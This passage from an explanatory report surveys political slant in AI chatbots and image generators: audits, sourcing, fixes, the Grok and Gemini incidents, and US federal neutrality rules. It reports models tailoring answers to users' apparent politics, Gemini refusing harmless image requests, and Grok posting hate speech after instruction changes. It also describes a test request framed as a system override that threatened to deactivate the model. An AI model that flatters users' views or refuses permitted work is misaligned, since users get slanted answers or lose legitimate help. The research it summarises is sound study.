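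Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far in response to the conservative label as to the progressive one, based on a measure of distance between sets of answers. Measured in shares of questions, the ratio is about three. The models also had much less room to move left. At the midpoint of each range, the progressive label moved the models about 58% of the way to agreeing with Democrats on every question, and the conservative label moved them about 61% of the way to agreeing with Democrats on none. The difference may therefore mostly reflect where the models started.

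The researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When no politics were mentioned, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Their left lean in ordinary questionnaires may therefore come partly from tailoring answers to whoever seems to be giving the test. But what a model says an asker wants is weak evidence of how it chose its own answer. The models may also have treated the party label as an instruction to answer like a conservative.

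### Asking with memory on and off

Few users state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot with memory might infer it from earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton University tested this between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their own accounts. The users had told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers didn't tell ChatGPT.

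The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

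ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so one answer with memory and one without would probably differ even if memory had no effect. The repeated answers show how much difference to expect from chance:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting.

If ratings with and without memory differ by 0.9 points on average, but two answers in the same setting differ by 0.8, memory accounts for only 0.1 points.

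The actual effect, counting movement in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. When the team took the users' parties into account, it found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. This is a small shift, equivalent to about one answer in twelve moving by a full point.

The team concludes that personalised answers contain "more partisan slant", but a shift towards the user's party can also make an answer more neutral. In one published example, a Republican asked about Ohio's Senate race and got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. In another, a Democrat asked about Michigan's race and got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with it on. The personalised answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

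The judges found such open recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. Sources and tone hardly differed between the two settings, so the team thinks the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

Chatbots are much more likely to pick a candidate when pressed. The research studio Convovo used the API to ask two models about nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton figures support that objection for ordinary questions, but the ban on hedging may have affected the results as much as the use of the API. According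 to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), NPR pressed five chatbots for voting advice and four gave lists of candidates.

The Princeton comparison has a strong design because the same person asks the same question in the same account, and only the memory setting changes. But it covers one product and a small group of volunteers, and one of the judges came from the company under test. Even with memory off, the model can often still access the user's full name and approximate location, so the audit may underestimate the total effect of personalisation.

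Some personalisation is also reasonable. If a farmer asks about tariffs, an answer about crop prices isn't necessarily flattery, even if it favours one party. The audit can't fully separate answers that are relevant to the user from answers that agree with the user.

The researchers call all these results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. In the version of *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) posted on 18 November, they still promise a more complete report, which had apparently not appeared by early December.

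### Partisan websites among the sources

Web search can bring in a slant that the model doesn't have. In September 2026, *Politico* published an audit by two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They tested whether chatbots cited "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered, and counted the answers that cited such a site.

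Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results at length. The chatbots cited pink slime sites in 48.2% of 168 answers and mentioned that the source was partisan in only one. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok had the lowest, at 7 of 24 (29.2%). The other five chatbots, also with 24 answers each, were all within four answers of one another.

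Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts say this may reflect how often the progressive sites post more than any bias in the chatbots. Because they based their questions on the sites' own coverage, the combined 48.2% doesn't estimate how often such sites appear in ordinary election answers. A citation also doesn't prove that the answer adopted the site's slant. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem too because, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out, it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

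*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 151,872 answers with about 1.57 million citations, or about ten per answer. On questions that repeated common attacks on Democratic candidates, partisan outlets made up 8.3% of the citations. This looks far lower than NewsGuard's figure, but it is a share of citations, while NewsGuard's is a share of answers. If 8.3% of citations were partisan and fell at random, about 58% of answers with ten citations would include at least one. The studies defined partisan sites differently, so this shows only that the two results are compatible.

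The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. On the attack questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. The study didn't include similar attacks on Republicans, so it can't show whether the two parties get the same treatment. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found a similar shift, from mostly government sources for plain questions to mostly news media for adversarial ones.

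In Forum AI's test of four chatbots, 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The rate for ChatGPT was 51%. Relying on these outlets could spread a government's account of events even if the model itself isn't biased towards that government.

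### One average, different answers

An average can hide a slant that depends on the reader. Suppose three chatbots answer a question about the asylum centre, on a scale from −2 (firmly against) to +2 (firmly in favour):

| | Answer to an opponent | Answer to a supporter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Chatbot C | Takes no position | Takes no position | 0 |

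A chatbot might give everyone a balanced answer, tell users on each side what they want to hear, or decline to take a side, which researchers often score as the midpoint. All three behaviours would look equally neutral in an audit that reported only the average.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* shows that such differences exist between real models. It covers 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 adapted its position to users on both sides, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Grok 4.3 adapted to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't shift its views towards those users' views.

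All six models adapted their answers to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the models that held back on abortion were able to adapt to users. Five of the six gave every user the same firm answers on climate change and Nazism. The conversations ran through APIs or on the researcher's own copies of open models, so the results may differ from what people see in the finished products.

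A fuller audit would report the average position, the gap between answers to users with opposite politics, and how often each group gets an answer at all. The Princeton result shows why the gap matters. If a chatbot has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users, and its memory moves the answers each group gets equally far towards that group's party, the average doesn't change.

Personalisation also creates a problem for the acceptability baseline, which relies on both sides judging the same text. Chatbot B might win high approval from supporters and opponents of the asylum centre by giving them different accounts of it. Raters would have to judge the answers written for both sides.

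Audits of this kind are hard to run on a large scale. A new account has no history for the chatbot's memory to draw on, so researchers need volunteers who will give them access to existing accounts. Wang and colleagues also warn that companies' terms of service may restrict the automated browsing these audits rely on.

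## Trials of fixes by developers and researchers

To reduce slant, a company can change the tool's standing instructions, train the model further, or have the model check its answer before the user sees it. Image services can also add words to the user's request. Changing the instructions is the quickest and cheapest option, but it has also caused some of the most public failures.

### Neutrality instructions

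Anthropic writes its standards for political conversations into Claude's system prompt. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and should present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the evidence or the morality. It should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can make "a substantial difference" but isn't foolproof. Its report gives no scores for the same model with and without the instructions, but outsiders could measure the difference because Anthropic publishes both the prompt and the test. Businesses that use Claude through the API can substitute their own instructions, so their customers may not benefit from Anthropic's.

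Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested a similar instruction by asking people to rate models' ordinary answers and answers from models told to take a neutral stance. Raters found the neutral answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. Harrison reports the direction of these changes but not their size, so the instruction may have removed most of the perceived slant or only a little.

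The neutral answers more often used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". An answer on the death penalty from one of Google's models gave strong arguments from both sides and mentioned that American states remain divided. This is better than omitting one side, but raters may also have rewarded the cautious vocabulary. An answer can describe an issue as complex and still give good arguments for only one side. Hall adds that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, which some users would regard as a slant.

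### Training towards written traits and lower scores

Character training changes the model itself. Anthropic writes a set of traits in the first person and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that better match them. After many rounds, the model tends to answer that way even when the system prompt doesn't mention politics. One trait is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers. Another is respect for traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints".

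Some of Anthropic's aims for Claude conflict. One trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but in its list of ideal behaviours the company also asks Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Someone who wants a persuasive letter against the asylum centre needs Claude to make that case. Under another trait, it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. This could discourage Claude from correcting a false belief, though Anthropic also asks it to be factually accurate.

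Anthropic's report doesn't compare Claude with a version trained without character training, so Claude's high scores for even-handedness don't show how much that training contributed. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and regularly revises the traits it trains for.

OpenAI uses its five-part bias measure both to test its models and to train them. The measure scores each fault separately so that developers can see what to work on. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o and o3 on all five parts. The remaining faults were mostly opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage, and escalation of the user's language. The models rarely dismissed the user's viewpoint or refused to answer.

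The overall improvement of about 30% is only a few hundredths of a point on the test's scale, because the earlier scores were already low. OpenAI doesn't say which changes produced the improvement, and GPT-5 differed from its predecessors in many ways unrelated to politics. The model used as the judge was also one of the models tested.

Training a model on the same measure used to score it can make the score misleading. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A model could learn to avoid scare quotes and first-person opinions, which a judge can easily spot, and still choose weaker evidence for one side. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, so it wouldn't detect slant from the sources a chatbot finds.

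### Correcting a summary before the user sees it

A company can also make a model check its own work. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tried this on summaries of speeches in the US Congress. They transcribed 100 videos, averaging just under eight minutes, and asked five small open models for summaries of about 100 words. Some requests were neutral, while others pushed the model to the left or right with phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values".

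One of the three fixes tested requires a summarising model to identify the policy, list the arguments that speakers made for and against it, plan a neutral opening and commit to neutrality before it writes the summary. Another trains the model further on pairs of summaries, making the preferred one in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

In the third fix, self-correction, the model first writes the one-sided draft that the user asked for. It then audits the draft, listing its loaded language, partisan framing and deference to the user's ideology. Finally, it rewrites the summary using the original transcript and the audit. The researchers tested this fix against a more forceful request, which was presented as a system override and threatened to deactivate the model if it disobeyed.

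An AI judge rated neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). These are the averages for the five models:

| Request and fix | Neutrality |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 4.24 |
| One-sided request, no fix | 1.72 |
| One-sided request, planning steps first | 4.16 |
| One-sided request, extra training | 3.98 |
| Forceful request, first draft | 2.47 |
| Forceful request, after audit and rewrite | 4.49 |

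The paper's abstract gives 2.14 as the average without a fix, but the individual scores average 1.72. The gains are large compared with either figure, though not for every model. Extra training raised Alibaba's Qwen only to 3.08, well below its 4.47 for neutral requests. Self-correction was more consistent and raised a Mistral model from 1.00, the lowest possible score, to 4.46.

Without these fixes, one-sided requests made summaries from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less neutral and less factually accurate. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead helped only slightly.

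The slant in this experiment came from the user's request, so the results are weak evidence of the slant a summariser shows by default. The closest evidence on default slant is the test by Huang and colleagues, in which no debiasing prompt improved every measure. Panchagnula and colleagues also had no human raters and used a larger Qwen model as the judge.

Self-correction takes more computation because the model has to write three texts for each summary. It also overrides the user's request. That is useful when the text will appear as an official record of a debate, but a student who openly asks for a conservative reading of a speech would get a neutral one. This is a fault by Anthropic's standard, under which Claude should argue either side well on request.

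### Grok's changing instructions

In 2025, changes to Grok's system prompt showed that companies can add slant with the same control they use to reduce it. In February, X users found an instruction that had briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The "white genocide" replies in May followed another change, which xAI said someone had made without authorisation, bypassing the usual review. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the company then added checks on such changes and began publishing the prompts.

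The *New York Times* later tested how successive system prompts had changed Grok's answers. Reporters put 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, each time with the system prompt from a different date, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". With the prompt of 6 July, in which xAI asked for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok said the left had been more violent.

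By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A short instruction can therefore change many answers without moving all of them in the intended direction.

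A business version of Grok without these editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of Grok's rightward slant on X. The business version wasn't necessarily neutral, though, since other studies have found that ChatGPT leans left.

The worst failure came on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company said it ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post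 it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or a political party. The instruction to reflect a post's tone helps explain the result, because following it in a thread full of hate speech meant joining in. xAI said it had removed the old code and reorganised the system to prevent a repeat.

xAI's account explains how the lines caused the failure, but presenting it only as an accident leaves something out. According to the *Times*' reconstruction, Grok already had an instruction to be politically incorrect on 6 July, the day before the faulty update. Outsiders couldn't easily have caught the problem either. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about not being afraid to offend did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published.

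A week later, xAI had to change the instructions again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its view on a controversial subject. xAI told the model in the new prompt to rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

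*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 3 adapted its position on abortion to users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The paper calls the newer version significantly more conservative but also says that its average position stayed flat, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

Since October 2025, xAI has also published Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its account of an Ohio abortion law with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia introduces the governor who signed the law as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia reports only the signing. A classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and almost 0 for Wikipedia's. The description may be accurate, so the difference is in the framing,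 and a single example can't establish a pattern.

Wikipedia articles with more revisions tend to show less bias, but Grokipedia hasn't reviewed its users' edits since around April 2026. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March, so its framing can reach people who never visit the site.

### Detecting new instructions from outside

Publishing a system prompt helps outsiders only if the published version is complete and current. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found that OpenAI and Google disclosed no system prompts for their leading models, and that Meta and DeepSeek disclosed none for the services they hosted themselves.

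Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect changes in a chatbot's answers without seeing the prompt. An auditor asks the chatbot the same few questions many times on two dates. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the auditor compares the average lists for the two dates. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the dates at random. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as different as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

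In one experiment, the researchers gave models a belief in a conspiracy theory and told them not to mention it. Although the questions were about politics in general, the method detected 61 or 62 of the 62 changes for each of three models. With Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected all 37 changes and flagged none of the 13 unchanged cases.

The method shows whether answers have changed, but not whether they have become more biased, so instructing the chatbot to write shorter sentences might also trigger it. Frequent testing would also produce false alarms, about 18 a year for an auditor who tested an unchanged chatbot daily at a 5% threshold. The method is best used to decide when to inspect a chatbot more closely.

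### Adding diversity to image requests

Image services can rewrite prompts to counter defaults such as the white male doctor. Pruna AI's *Addressing bias in models* describes a simple version that picks at random from lists of ethnicities, ages and other traits and adds the results to the prompt. "A doctor in a hospital" might become "an Asian, middle-aged doctor in a hospital". The service can give the terms different weights to match its target mix.

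This method takes little computation and works with any image model, but the random choice doesn't depend on the rest of the request. In Pruna AI's example, "European" has a weight of 15%. If a service applied those weights to "a blacksmith in a Viking village", 85% of the requests would specify a non-European blacksmith.

Rewriting prompts in more detail can also introduce stereotypes, as Urman and colleagues found. To make images more representative, Pruna AI suggests replacing the prompt "a person at a market" with one describing a Moroccan woman in traditional clothes in a busy souk full of colourful spices. The new prompt specifies a country but relies on a familiar cliché.

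Adobe's Firefly was an early example of this approach. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* reports that Firefly seemed to rewrite requests automatically to vary skin tone and gender. It produced more variety than Midjourney, sometimes with comical results. In tests for Spain and Germany, it also adapted pictures of presidential candidates to the user's country, but mainly by changing the flags and background. The scenes still looked American, and neither country elects a president by popular vote. When AlgorithmWatch asked for a doctor from Ghana with a child in an Oslo hospital, Firefly and two other generators failed to show a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child.

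### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model, and complaints soon followed. A Reddit user asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got pictures of a woman who wasn't white, according to Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection*. Other users posted inaccurate pictures of popes and of people in nineteenth-century Germany. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to depict white people.

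*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature. A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan said the tuning failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range".

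A rule that adds ethnic variety whenever the user hasn't specified an ethnicity explains the historical errors. It would treat "a German soldier in 1943" like the dog walker, even though the date and the army make some ethnicities far more likely than others. The tuning needed a way to detect such context in a prompt.

Raghavan also said that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He said Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group. A user could therefore get an inaccurate picture for one request and a refusal for another.

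Raghavan's post doesn't say exactly what Google had added or whether it used prompt rewriting, but one user's screenshot suggests it did. When the user asked for a picture of the founders of the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, Gemini declined to draw them but offered a description that included "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The request in the screenshot mentioned neither. Screenshots are weak evidence, because people can edit them or leave out earlier messages, but Gemini's reply would make sense if Google had added hidden words to the request.

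Google announced on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would again generate images of people (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). The feature used a new model, Imagen 3, and went first to paying customers who used the app in English. Quartz quotes a Google director who credited technical improvements, better test sets, "red-teaming exercises" (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and clear product principles. This list of procedures doesn't explain how the new version decides when to show a range of people.

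Google's later images suggest that finding the right amount of variety is still difficult. In 2024, critics said Gemini showed too few white people, but the newer Google model in Balestri's audit showed almost only white people. The models and requests were different, so this comparison can't establish what effect the repairs had.

### Users who ask for diversity

Users can also write the diversity instruction themselves. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes*, tested this on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4, xAI's Grok-2 Image and two open models, FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. They requested images of chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes, first with a plain prompt and then with diversity instructions added. They generated ten images for each combination of model, job and prompt, and human annotators labelled the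 apparent gender and race of the people shown.

With the plain prompt, four of the models produced no female software engineers. With the diversity prompt, women made up 30% to 100% of the software engineers in those models' images. But Grok went from showing only male software engineers to showing only female ones, and three models showed only female nurses under both prompts.

Across all 25 combinations of model and job, women's average share of the images rose from 52% to 75%. But the average distance from an even split fell only from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points, because the prompts replaced many of the old imbalances with new ones. Only Stable Diffusion came much closer to equal shares, while DALL-E and Imagen moved further away.

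Race followed a similar pattern, with the white share of people labelled Asian, Black or white falling from an average of 56% to 15%. When the prompt asked for diversity, Stable Diffusion showed no white people in any of the five jobs. Its nurses changed from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian, so neither set of images was more racially varied than before.

Each combination had only ten images, so one picture changes a share by ten percentage points. The exact figures for any one job are therefore unreliable, though the overall pattern is more reliable. A model generates each picture independently of the others, so a request for diversity can push every picture in the same direction. A user who wants five men and five women would do better to request the men and the women separately.

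### Fine-tuning on balanced images

Balanced fine-tuning tries to change an image generator's default output without adding words to the request. A developer trains the model further on images with the intended mix, such as equal numbers of male and female engineers, so that a plain request produces that mix. If the training examples also include historical scenes, the model could in principle learn to vary the people it shows as dog walkers but not those it shows as Vikings. Other methods adjust the numbers that represent the request or change how the model samples images.

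Raza and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions several risks of these methods, which they didn't test themselves. Image quality can fall, the model can start producing nearly identical pictures, or it can overcorrect. Retraining also costs more than a new prompt, and outsiders can seldom see what a company has done. In the audit of 13 models, Amazon's Nova Canvas came unusually close to equal shares of men and women, but any of fine-tuning, prompt rewriting or its original training images could explain that result.

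### Whether fixes only hide the bias

Critics can argue that these fixes suppress bias in the cases that developers measure but leave the underlying tendency in place. The tendency is still visible in self-correction, where the Mistral model's draft got the worst possible neutrality score and only the rewrite was neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok also adapted its answers on gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned before, so a fix that covers only known topics could miss others. Paired prompts can also miss a slant that appears only when the user hasn't picked a side.

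Developers can reply that users read the final answer, not the discarded draft. A civil servant with strong opinions can still write a fair briefing, and people judge the briefing. This defence is reasonable as long as the fix works wherever people use the tool. It fails when a business removes the system prompt, when a conversation moves to an untested subject, or when the company changes its instructions overnight, as xAI did.

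Training may hold up better than a prompt in such cases, but the results from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show whether it does. A company could test this by leaving some topics, languages and types of task out of the training and reporting results on them separately, which would make it easy to see if a fix worked only on familiar questions.

### Whether forced balance misstates facts

The opposite worry is that the fixes overcorrect. Suppose someone asks whether the asylum centre will increase crime. The police officer in the news story reports no rise near a similar centre, so an answer that gave equal weight to a rumour would look balanced but mislead the reader. In a milder case in May 2025, Grok refused to compare left-wing and right-wing violence, and so withheld existing research.

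In their written standards, Anthropic asks for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Most of the models in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* also distinguished settled questions from disputed ones by keeping to their positions on climate change and Nazism, though Grok adapted its answers to climate sceptics more than the others did.

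These replies show that neutrality doesn't require false balance, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled. Hall advises companies to choose which values they won't compromise on and accept that some people will perceive a slant. Neutrality is hardest when one party disputes a well-supported finding, because a company must then either misstate the evidence or lose some users' approval.

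For images, the objection depends on whether the picture is meant to represent facts. Varying the ethnicity of an imaginary dog walker misstates nothing, but it can misstate the facts in a picture of a German army unit in 1943 or in a set of images presented as typical of a profession. Google's error was to apply a rule that is reasonable for imaginary scenes to pictures meant to represent facts.

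### Gains and remaining faults

The gains for the four tools were measured on different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable. The rewriting figures come from van Nuenen's test of instructions to preserve the author's voice.

| Tool | Fix | Measured gain | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Changes guided by OpenAI's bias measure | Bias scores about 30% lower than for earlier models | Bias on emotionally charged questions; cause of the gain unknown |
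| Image generator | User's request for diversity | Women among software engineers up from 0% to 30–100% in four models | New imbalances, such as all-female or all-Black sets |
| Summariser | Audit and rewrite before the user sees the summary | Neutrality up from 2.47 to 4.49 out of 5 after forceful one-sided requests | Effect on default slant untested; no human raters |
| Rewriting tool | Instruction to preserve the author's voice | Changes in style 28–38% smaller | Most changes still in the same direction; political shifts persist under similar instructions |

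## Government rules on political neutrality in AI

Developers set their own standards for political neutrality unless a government sets them. The United States applies neutrality terms to the models that federal agencies buy. The European Union regulates discrimination and large-scale risks to public debate, and China requires public AI services to support official values.

### The American order on "woke AI"

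*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

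The order binds federal agencies, not companies. A company can still sell a partisan chatbot to the public, but agencies shouldn't buy it. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts. If a vendor breaks these terms, doesn't fix the problem and loses the contract as a result, it pays the cost of removing the model.

The ban on partisan judgments includes the word "intentionally", so it doesn't clearly cover a lean that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text. Even a deliberate slant might be acceptable if the vendor is open about it, since the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or test results. For example, xAI deliberately instructed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims, but it could point out that it publishes its prompts.

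The order also doesn't directly cover image generators, because it applies to models that answer in natural language. Yet two of its three examples are about images. In one, a model, evidently Google's Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

### What vendors have to show

The White House budget office issued its instructions to agencies in December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every vendor of a language model must supply four things:

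- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

None of these has to include a test for political slant. An agency that wants more assurance can request the system prompt, the results of any bias tests (such as paired prompts), and details of changes made to comply with foreign laws. The guidance exempts national security systems, applies to image tools only "where practicable", and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

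In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and can decide how much detail to give. Complaints about biased answers also usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down.

### Different rules in different agencies

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy published its clause in May, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), early in the year and a much-changed final version in the autumn.

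| Clause | What the model or vendor must do | Who tests for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The contractor, with yearly checks |
| GSA, first draft | Not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as DEI | The government, which need not reveal its tests |
| GSA, final version | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | The government, if it chooses |

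The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order because it covers what the model does by default, whatever the developer intended. Read literally, it also protects every viewpoint, including conspiracy theories, which conflicts with its requirement for factual answers. Contractors must run paired-prompt tests where feasible, using "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves unclear who writes the questions. If a contractor doesn't fix a breach, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

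GSA's first draft left out the order's exception for judgments that the user prompts, so an agency could have treated a one-sided letter as a breach even if an official had asked for it. After two rounds of public comment, GSA removed most of the neutrality wording, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots and AI document tools among the products covered, so the clause can also apply to summarising and rewriting.

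The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the order's original principles, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Pentagon offices can adapt the wording to each purchase, so a company could face several definitions of neutrality for the same model.

Neither the budget office's guidance nor the Energy and GSA clauses set a pass mark for neutrality. An official given the scores from Anthropic's even-handedness test, 97% for Gemini and 66% for Llama, would have no rule for deciding whether either model was neutral enough.

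### No public case of a refused contract

By early December 2026, no agency had publicly refused or ended a contract because a model broke the neutrality principle. Grok was the most obvious candidate for such action. Hickok's organisation and other campaign groups told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" claims and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. When Hickok wrote in March, the government had taken no action, and Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users.

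xAI's contract with the government, at 42 cents per agency, began in September 2025 and runs for 18 months. It predates the guidance, under which agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before extending them. Grok could therefore remain in use until about March 2027 without any neutrality terms.

The government did try to remove Anthropic's products, but the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about Claude's political answers. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then banned its products across the government, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Trump also called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

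In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's position in a parallel case.

### Arguments over the order

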